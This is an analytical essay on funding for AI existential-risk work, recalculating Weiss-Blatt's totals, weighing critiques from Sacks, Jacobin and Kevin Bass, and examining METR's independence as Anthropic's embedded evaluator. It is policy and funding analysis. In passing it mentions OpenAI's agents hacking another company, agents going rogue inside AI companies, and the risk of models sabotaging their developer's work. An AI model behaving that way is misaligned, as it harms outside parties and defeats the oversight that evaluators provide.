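Rao says that arguments about membership quickly become scholastic, but his warning that the formation's power is growing depends on who belongs to it. Under such a loose definition, Bengio could count because he worries about existential risk, or not count because he came to that worry late and from outside. If an author decides who belongs after seeing who became influential, the formation will always look influential. An author could avoid this by choosing the test beforehand, for example by counting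 only officials who had worked for an EA organisation or cited its research.

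## Nirit Weiss-Blatt's totals for AI existential-risk funding

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, maps the field by adding up its grants. Her total for AI existential-risk funding rose from about half a billion dollars in December 2023 to $2.879 billion in October 2026. Most of the big grants are easy to confirm, but the latest total includes at least $1 billion that Coefficient Giving only expected to commit in 2026. Removing that and some other doubtful items leaves between $1.25 billion and $1.88 billion. David Sacks used an earlier total to argue that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, but there is little support for that claim in polls.

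### How the total grew

The half-billion figure in Techdirt covered grants since 2014. Weiss-Blatt sensibly counted only grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, which lowered the total by leaving out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

The same article said that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. This was out of date by 2023, because Buterin's 2021 gift was worth far more than anything Musk had given. Weiss-Blatt later noted, in the post that values the gift at $665 million (saved in *Test Information Space*), that two earlier summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left it out. With the gift included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and summarized the overall figure as "over $1 Billion".

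So more than half of the lower total was a single gift. A funder had received that gift, while the other sums were grants that funders had made. The institute could hold the gift for decades or spend it on its own staff. If it granted $10 million to a university, a map that counted both the gift and the grant would count that $10 million twice.

In "Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem", published on 17 October 2026, Weiss-Blatt counted $486.2 million for the Future of Life Institute and its affiliates, well below the value of Buterin's gift. Most of the increase came from Coefficient Giving.

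| Funder | Weiss-Blatt's 2026 figure |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million |
| Total | $2.879 billion |

She did not count every large sum she found. She left out another $868.4 million, which would have brought the total to about $3.75 billion.

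### The 2026 total, recalculated

Coefficient Giving's own figures account for most of its total in the table. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was "on track" to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These total about $1.52 billion, which would leave roughly $515 million for the years before 2024. That is plausible, given that Weiss-Blatt had found half a billion dollars from all funders by the end of 2023, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

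The $1 billion for 2026 was a forecast, and removing it reduces the total to $1.88 billion. The Future of Life line also counts money moved between affiliated bodies, which has not yet paid for anything outside them. The safest minimum omits the whole line, which leaves $1.39 billion. This certainly excludes too much, since the institute does make outside grants.

The last two lines are small and hard to check. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit concerned with AI misuse and conflict, gave around $30 million in 2025, according to a page on the EA Forum. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, ran a $10 million AI safety programme that year, so the $30 million listed for it may include an estimate for 2026. Without these two lines, the total is $1.25 billion.

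| | Running total |
|---|---|
| All five funders | $2.879 billion |
| Without Coefficient Giving's $1 billion forecast | $1.879 billion |
| Also without the Future of Life network | $1.392 billion |
| Also without Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences | $1.250 billion |

The minimum could be lower still. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis that put the funder's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of its giving. That total probably undercounts 2024, for which Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* lists about $50 million but the funder reports $168 million. Correcting 2024 and adding 2025 brings Coefficient Giving's total to about $805 million and the minimum for the whole field to about $1 billion.

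These sums include commitments that funders will pay over several years. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half was for health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and more than $150 million had already gone to biosecurity. That left less than $850 million for AI, farm animals and everything else. So either the plans grew after Berger spoke, or a good part of the $1 billion for AI will reach grantees in later years.

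However, it would be unfair to judge a map published in October 2026 without counting any of that year's money. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Weiss-Blatt was right that spending had risen very fast. The range of $1.25 billion to $1.88 billion estimates what the field had spent by the end of 2025, but the yearly commitments are a better guide to where spending is heading.

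The Bull Moose Project alleges in a report that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and that donors have pledged $37.8 billion more, according to a New York Post article reposted on bubbles.town. The first figure is twice Weiss-Blatt's. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in its whole history, including grants for malaria and farm animals, so it is hard to see how the network could have spent $5.9 billion on AI "doomerism" unless the report counted a lot of unrelated charity.

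### What counts as existential-risk money

The total for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI risk depends on what is counted. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical safety research. Adding security and fieldbuilding, meaning grants to train and recruit people, brings the total to $351 million. The socialist magazine Jacobin took a figure of $490 million from a public grants database, and that figure covers all "long-term and existential risk". None of these figures is wrong, but the largest is about three times the smallest, and a critic and a defender could each choose a convenient one.

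Biosecurity accounts for part of the difference. Coefficient Giving lists it separately from AI, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. A map of AI funding should leave out most of this money. Some of it is for dangers that AI could make worse, such as engineered viruses, but better protective equipment would also help in an ordinary pandemic.

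Within AI, the largest grants vary in how closely they match the label:

- Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research. This was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, and it belongs in any total.
- Epoch AI's $68 million pays for benchmarks, data and new work on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving funds it because of AI risk, but investors and people who want faster progress can use the same data.
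- The $97 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology paid for research on technology and national security, much of which has nothing to do with extinction.

The smaller funders support an even wider range of work. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk, which fits the label well. It also lists $2.95 million for the Improve the News Foundation, which is doubtful because the grant is for news and because Max Tegmark founded both organisations. Macroscopic has funded a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems, which is at least as much about protecting machines from people as about protecting people from machines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI. If earlier rounds were similar,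 roughly $30 million of the $216 million in Weiss-Blatt's table went to other things.

Her 2026 title refers to existential-risk money rather than effective-altruist money, so including Schmidt Sciences is defensible. But Schmidt is not known as an effective altruist, and his foundation also pays for work that makes AI more capable. Citing the $2.879 billion as effective-altruist money therefore misstates what she counted.

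None of the five lines is for the FTX Future Fund, although critics regularly mention Sam Bankman-Fried when they cite her totals. The Future Fund made AI grants in 2022, and Weiss-Blatt named it as a source in 2023. By June 2022 it had reported about $132 million in grants and investments for all causes, so its AI grants can only have been a small part of any total above $1 billion. FTX also paid the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million that year, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators later went to court for information about the payments. The $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic was an investment, so it doesn't belong in a count of grants.

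### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X. He argued that "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, covers the post. Its headline calls this a "$1 billion plot" to brainwash the public, though Roytburg does not quote Sacks using the word "plot" or "brainwash".

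Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, told Fortune that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth. It added that AI also posed unprecedented risks, that leaders of both parties agreed about this, and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the foundation opposes technology, but it does not include how much Open Philanthropy had spent on persuading the public, which was Sacks's complaint.

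Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Roytburg more directly. He said that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. He also pointed out that Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt considers the ecosystem "a top down one" whose size makes it look like a grassroots movement. Both could be right, because groups with the same donor don't necessarily follow a common plan.

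Sacks's argument requires that the donors spent a good part of the $1 billion on reaching the public, and that this spending changed people's minds. The first condition is doubtful, because most of the money in Weiss-Blatt's totals went to researchers, fellowships and think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on persuading elite institutions, and it describes social media videos as a change of strategy. ControlAI, a campaign group, did try to reach ordinary people when it sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

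Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, made a similar point on the EA Forum (as lukeprog). He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, and that public argument was a small part of what was needed. His examples included chip export controls, the AI labs' safety policies and the draft code of practice for Europe's AI Act. Sacks could reasonably quote this as an admission that the network seeks quiet influence over policy, but it counts against the claim that the money went on mass propaganda.

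### Why Americans distrust AI

Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. China and the United States differ in too many ways for this to show much, including in what their media can publish. Other Western countries make a better comparison. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which published the same two percentages, also reported 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. These donors have spent far less in both countries, yet people there are about as sceptical as Americans. The index also reported that the American figure had risen four points since 2022, whereas a successful campaign against AI would be expected to lower it.

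The Pew Research Center's surveys give Sacks's view somewhat more support. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. The two open letters about extinction and a pause came out in 2023, and their organisers relied on the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map. But most people also first heard of ChatGPT that year, so either the letters or ChatGPT could explain the rise. The next two years are better evidence for separating these explanations, because Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 while Pew's figure barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

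People's stated reasons also fit Adelstein's account better than Sacks's. In 2025, Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter has carried similar evidence. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory page, shows that she covered a study under a headline saying that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. She wrote that years of extinction messages had "failed to resonate". If she is right, the donors cannot have manufactured the distrust Sacks described, at least not with talk of extinction.

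The timing is also a problem for Sacks's theory. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers put numbers on the risk of extinction, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online. Americans had already distrusted AI for years. A later poll might well find extinction higher on the list of worries, and Sacks's theory would then be worth reconsidering, but only for the period after September.

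The other side's money hasn't won over the public either. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), published less than three weeks before the November midterm elections, reported that the fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter and faced voters who wanted AI regulated. Funds that support AI safety had become a major source of campaign money by then, but both sides were spending to influence voters who already had an opinion.

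A weaker version of Sacks's claim is easier to defend. The donors funded many of the experts whom journalists and officials consult about AI, so they probably influenced which risks Washington policymakers heard about. Trump's allies were still making the stronger accusation in September 2026.

### Does the movement fund itself?

Critics on the left have a different complaint about the same money. In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement advertises malaria nets but has become a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group around the technology industry. He calculates that of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk and only about $150 million to global health and development.

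The first number is about right, but the second is probably much too low. In a memo for Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimates that about 50% of the money Coefficient Giving moved in 2025 went to catastrophic risks and about 35% to global health. Coefficient Giving reports directing over $1 billion that year, so 35% would be at least $350 million, more than twice Davis's figure. The database he used falls well short of Coefficient Giving's reported total, and missing or differently labelled grants may explain the gap.

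Coefficient Giving is also only part of the movement. Moore estimates that about half of the money effective-giving organisations moved in 2025 was for global health and about 30% was for catastrophic risks. Without Coefficient Giving, the shares are about 70% and 10%. The word "increasingly" has some basis, since the overall share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024. But in 2026 Coefficient Giving also planned to give $1 billion to GiveWell's charities, which it called a one-off surge, and that money pays for things like malaria nets for people outside the movement.

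Davis's claims about who receives the AI money are better supported. In his annual letter, Berger describes how Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, a field in which Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife joined the staff of MATS in December 2025. So the people giving out the money, those receiving it and those training the next applicants often know one another well. Any small specialised field has such ties, and none of this is improper in itself.

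This amounts to a movement "funding itself" only if AI safety researchers are all part of effective altruism, and many are not. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist chosen for his mathematics, set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A stricter test would count only grants whose purpose is to build the movement. Moore puts Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget for careers and effective giving at around $30 million, about 1.5% of the $2 billion it expected to give away. That budget was around $10 million a year earlier, though, and Berger told Smith that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure".

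Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a technical plan for safe AI, and isn't neglected, because Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion. The second argument confuses investment in Anthropic with funding for safety research. Investors value Anthropic for the products it can sell, and they would not necessarily pay for research that benefits everyone or slows a product down. The first argument is better, though Berger's letter gives a reason to disagree. More capable models had made practical safety experiments easier by early 2025, and since then researchers have lacked money and staff more than ideas.

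A more serious problem is that safety research can speed up AI development. One of Davis's examples is training models on human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. If some grants have this effect, they may do harm by the funder's own standards, and counting them as money spent to reduce existential risk is misleading even if no grant is counted twice.

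In 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker judged this spending by the movement's own standard of lives saved per dollar. He said the half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one for every $5,000. At that price, the $1.25 billion to $1.88 billion committed by the end of 2025 could have saved between 250,000 and 376,000 lives. People who think AI might kill billions can still prefer the AI grants, even if the grants reduce the danger only slightly. But they are relying on an estimate of the danger that nobody can check, whereas researchers have tested malaria nets in trials.

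### One dominant funder

Coefficient Giving accounts for 71% of Weiss-Blatt's total, or 55% without the forecast for 2026. Longterm Wiki estimates that it provides about 60% of outside funding for AI safety. Any of these shares is large enough to affect how grantees behave, even if the funder never asks them for anything.

Suppose a researcher at a funded institute concludes that AI is much less dangerous than the funder believes. Publishing might put the institute's next grant at risk. If the funder supplied 5% of the field's money, she could move to another institute. But if it supplies more than half, most other institutes depend on it too, and their directors may also worry about what it will think. She may publish anyway, and the funder may admire her for it, but she has an incentive to keep quiet as long as she can't be sure how it will react. That incentive would explain why several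 of the sceptical researchers who spoke to Politico in 2023 asked not to be named.

Some grantees depend completely on philanthropy. When Smith asked whether organisations like Redwood Research would exist without it, Berger said they "clearly would not". Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack another company in July 2026, so it matters that Redwood can report what it finds. Its funding gives it no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI. A funder that believes AI is dangerous would more likely be pleased by alarming results, so the bias to check for is towards alarming findings.

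Recent changes at Coefficient Giving both strengthen and weaken these incentives. To move faster, it now requires sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant, and it approved Tsimerman's money 12 days after the first conversation. With so few people deciding, applicants know exactly whose opinion counts. Staff also propose new organisations and encourage existing ones to ask for more money, which gives the funder a say in what the field works on. Longer grants have the opposite effect, because a group with three years of money can displease its funder in the first year and still have time to look for another. Berger's letter warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", so the leadership at least recognises the danger.

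More donors would help only if they made their own decisions. In 2025 more than $200 million of the money that Coefficient Giving directed came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. But the same staff advised on those grants, so grantees still had to impress the same people. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* that AI safety should diversify its funding before employees of the AI companies become rich enough to pay for it. Donations from those employees would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the employees would own shares in the companies that many of the field's researchers are supposed to be checking.

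## The claim that Anthropic's shares pay for its evaluators

Coefficient Giving's main donors own part of Anthropic. On 14 September 2026, Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published a diagram, built around those shares, of what he calls the "Anthropic Network" and asked Congress to investigate the network. He claimed that METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named as a possible outside evaluator, was "on Anthropic's payroll". That is false. METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and Good Ventures, the foundation that holds the shares, isn't among the donors it names. But Bass was right that a good deal of AI safety funding now depends on Anthropic's value. METR also has other ties to Anthropic that matter more than the shares.

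### From Moskovitz's shares to METR's reports

Bass's argument is a chain, and each step depends on the one before:

1. Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they now make up most of the portfolio.
2. The shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.
3. Good Ventures provides most of the money for the safety organisations around Anthropic.
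4. Those organisations will be richer if Anthropic prospers, and many will close if it fails.
5. METR therefore can't afford to publish anything that seriously harms Anthropic.

Bass extends the chain to the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists who cover AI, and lists The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times and TIME among the outlets that have carried its "AI Doom" articles. He leaves out that editors at those outlets decide what to print. In his account, Tarbell frightens the public, METR offers evaluation as the remedy, and both get more money as Anthropic grows.

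### What the shares are worth

Moskovitz has pledged to give away any returns from Anthropic. Giving the shares to a foundation is one way to keep that pledge, because a foundation can't hand its assets back to the donor. When these shares rise, his foundation has more to give away, but he doesn't get richer.

The two values are Bass's own. A private foundation reports the market value of its investments once a year on a tax return, Form 990-PF, so Good Ventures' return for 2025 can show what it held that December. The $7.7 billion is a value from the middle of 2026, which that return doesn't cover, so it has to be an estimate based on what investors were then paying for Anthropic's shares.

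The $7.7 billion estimate is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when $500 million would have bought about 0.8% of the company. That stake would be worth $7.7 billion if Anthropic were worth about $950 billion, and Jacobin put its value in 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. At Jacobin's figure, the stake would be worth about $12 billion, or somewhat less because Anthropic has issued new shares since. A stock market listing gives the shares a public price, but outsiders would still need to know how many the foundation has kept.

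If these values are roughly right, Anthropic shares could well make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. But Moskovitz and Cari Tuna can add to the foundation from the rest of their fortune, so the shares aren't necessarily most of what the couple can give.

Bass's prediction that the funders would "go under" with Anthropic is much weaker. By November 2025, Coefficient Giving had helped the couple give away over $4 billion, eight times what Bass says the Anthropic shares were worth at the start of that year. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, before the shares rose sharply. If Anthropic failed, the field would probably lose much of its growth since then and some of the newest groups might close, but most of the older organisations started with other funding.

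### Is METR on Anthropic's payroll?

METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. On its website, METR names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as the source of its first large grant. Other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a grant from either.

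METR also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. Its rule used to be looser. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the EA Forum that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding. Under that rule, an Anthropic researcher could have given part of a salary to METR, which is the closest that METR's published rules have come to making Bass's claim true.

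Some money from Anthropic's investors does reach METR indirectly. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) points to $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and his fund has recommended money for METR. METR also accepts money from pooled funds and doesn't name their donors on its website.

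Anthropic itself also gives METR free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models, as do several other companies. Gyges thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, but adds that it never would. METR needs the tokens for its tests, so they are more like an inspector's access than a salary. But METR also uses them for general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

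### How much METR depends on the shares

METR's dependence on the shares is the fraction of its income that comes from Good Ventures, directly or through others, multiplied by the fraction of Good Ventures' wealth that is in Anthropic. METR doesn't publish the first fraction, and the public version of a charity's tax return leaves out donors' names, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that METR raises $40 million a year and that the whole $10 million from the RAND programme is one year's money from Good Ventures. Good Ventures then provides 25% of METR's income. Suppose also that Anthropic shares make up 60% of Good Ventures' assets, and that the foundation cuts every grant in proportion to any fall in its assets. If the shares became worthless, METR would lose 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of its income.

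| Illustrative case | Income from the funder | Funder's assets in Anthropic | Income lost if the shares became worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, low estimate | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| METR, as above | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| A group living almost entirely on the funder | 90% | 60% | 54% |

A group in the last row would have good reason to care whether Anthropic survives. Redwood Research, which runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, is probably much closer to that row than METR is, so METR is a poor example for Bass's argument.

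These percentages also overstate METR's reason to go easy on Anthropic, because hardly any report could destroy the company. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, METR would lose 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of its income, or $300,000. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model might halve the company's value, and METR would lose $3 million, a substantial sum. But METR's other donors supply $30 million in this example, and many of them presumably give because they expect honest findings, so losing their trust could cost METR far more.

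### Owning shares and paying an evaluator

A payment from Anthropic would give the company a kind of control over an evaluator that the shares don't. If Anthropic paid METR $10 million a year and disliked a report, it could end the contract, and METR alone would lose a quarter of its income. Anthropic can't do this through Good Ventures, because it doesn't choose the foundation's grants. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also leave Good Ventures with less money for malaria nets and farm animals, so the loss wouldn't fall only on the evaluator who caused it. Good Ventures can also sell the shares, at least once there is a market for them.

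The shares do create a conflict of interest, but mainly for the funder. Coefficient Giving's staff decide which evaluators and campaigns to support, and they will have more to give if Anthropic prospers. They might unintentionally favor groups that want Anthropic supervised over groups that want it closed. They might also be more willing to fund harsh work on OpenAI, since Anthropic could benefit from damage to a competitor. Researchers could look for both biases in the grant records. Bass focused instead on METR, where the shares have the least effect.

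Bass's complaint about the payroll would have been accurate if he had made it about Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic does pay to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it could easily survive losing the contract. But it also has a business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, and the managers of that business would hardly welcome a damning report.

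### Friends, a shared office and access

Gyges published a better criticism of METR two days after Bass's post. Most of it does not depend on Moskovitz having bought shares in Anthropic.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Several prominent METR employees, including Ajeya Cotra, now on its technical staff, used to work at Coefficient Giving. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, in some of its early work.

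An evaluator who is friends with Anthropic's researchers could easily give them the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result, and nobody outside would know. Barnes said METR hires from the same small community because labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at the labs and has to compete with the labs for them. This is a good reason, but it also means that an evaluator may want a job at Anthropic some day, which is another incentive to be lenient. For an individual researcher, that incentive could easily outweigh any change in the value of Good Ventures' portfolio.

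METR is more financially independent than ordinary auditors, who are paid by the companies whose accounts they audit. But auditors have a legal advantage, since the law requires listed companies to have an audit and sets rules on auditors' shareholdings and family ties. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. That would cost little and answer the criticism better than any statement from METR.

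METR's small size is another weakness. It has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges joked that METR might not have enough people working on evaluations for a game of poker. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, but even 25 people couldn't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size, so they could only check selected claims.

Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had written that embedding evaluators in AI companies has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR's staff know that Anthropic could end the arrangement, which might make them careful about how they word a criticism.

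Gyges goes too far in two places. First, Gyges suggests that Coefficient Giving gave RAND money on the understanding that it would reach METR, and calls this "a shell game" while admitting to having no proof. Second, Gyges accuses METR of being complicit in a lie because it did not correct Amodei's comparison. METR had been frank about its limits before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. That statement predates the new arrangement, though, and METR's role is now much closer to an auditor's.

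### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October, a month after Gyges's article. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what an evaluator needs, including expertise and independence. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR's refusal of company money fits the financial part of this standard well, but the operational part is harder to meet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR could survive without the office space, but it depends on Anthropic for the access this work requires, as would any evaluator that looked as closely.

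The terms partly address Gyges's criticism. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it can't veto the findings. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. This matters because outsiders can't easily repeat METR's work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. (Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.) So readers have to trust METR's findings without seeing any evidence that Anthropic had it remove.

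Ending the arrangement would have drawbacks for Anthropic. It committed publicly to embedded evaluators in September, and it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the pledge doesn't oblige Anthropic to use METR. Anthropic already works with Accenture and SecureBio, and could in principle keep the pledge while replacing a critical evaluator with a milder one.

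Government funding and a legal right of entry would address much of this. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government-backed evaluator would be much closer to the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, provided Anthropic could not choose the evaluator.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

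If Bass is right, METR can be expected to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. METR has sometimes agreed with the company. For example, after reading an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work, it endorsed Anthropic's assessment and praised the access it had received.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, published both versions and explained the differences. An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic's share price could have published only the updated version.

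METR's first assessment after the embedding began came out on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

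METR could publish that notice because it had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers, and whether any finding depended heavily on what Anthropic removed. The notice is useful to anyone who doubts the assessment. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside experts, who can't see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

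Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is believable, since details of how it speeds up research would help its competitors. But the same details could embarrass Anthropic, and only METR and Anthropic know how often the redacted material was both useful to competitors and embarrassing. This supports Gyges's criticism much more than Bass's, because Anthropic limited what the public learned by controlling information, which didn't require any influence over METR's donors.

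The May review and the November notice show that METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but an evaluator could publish moderate criticism and keep quiet about something worse. A fairer test would compare how METR treats several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside AI companies. If the shares biased METR, we would expect it to be gentler with Anthropic than with the other three when the evidence is equally bad.

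Bass's theory is harder to test than this, because it fits almost any result. He says METR can't afford to hurt Anthropic, so a reassuring report would confirm his theory. But he also says that frightening claims about AI create "hype for the models" and bring in money, so an alarming report would confirm it too. The same problem applies to Tarbell. When its journalists write that Claude is dangerous, they give customers and regulators a reason to avoid Anthropic, yet Bass counts their articles as part of Anthropic's business model. To test his theory, he would need to say beforehand which findings would hurt Anthropic and which would help it, then check whether METR and Tarbell's journalists held back the ones that would hurt it.

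### Safety money and AI share prices

A milder version of Bass's argument had appeared ten days before his post. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger had projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

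Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes both depend on AI. If so, a sharp fall in AI shares might force both donors to cut their grants in the same year.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% of it in Anthropic, and spends a tenth of its assets each year. If the shares double, its assets rise to $16 billion and its yearly grants from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. If the shares halve, its assets fall to $7 billion and its grants to $700 million. Groups already on two- or three-year grants would be partly protected from the cut, but new applicants would face it immediately.

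How much harm this does depends on why the shares fall. If investors decide that AI is much less capable than they had thought, there is also less need for safety research, and a smaller budget may be enough. This is an argument for keeping the shares, because the foundation has the most money if AI advances fastest, which is when it expects to need it most. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging. The argument fails if the shares fall because of a serious accident, since the foundation would be cutting its grants when independent investigators were most needed.

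METR has protected itself from some of this by raising money from foundations with no obvious link to AI and by refusing donations from the companies' employees. The second policy may become expensive if, as Berger projects, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI become some of the largest new donors to AI safety. But the policy's wording apparently still lets an employee give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR on their own. METR could close that gap by asking pooled funds how much of their money comes from the companies' staff. It could also publish the share of its income that comes from each large donor, so that outsiders could work out how dependent it really is.

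## The claim that effective altruists coordinated the 2026 call for a slowdown

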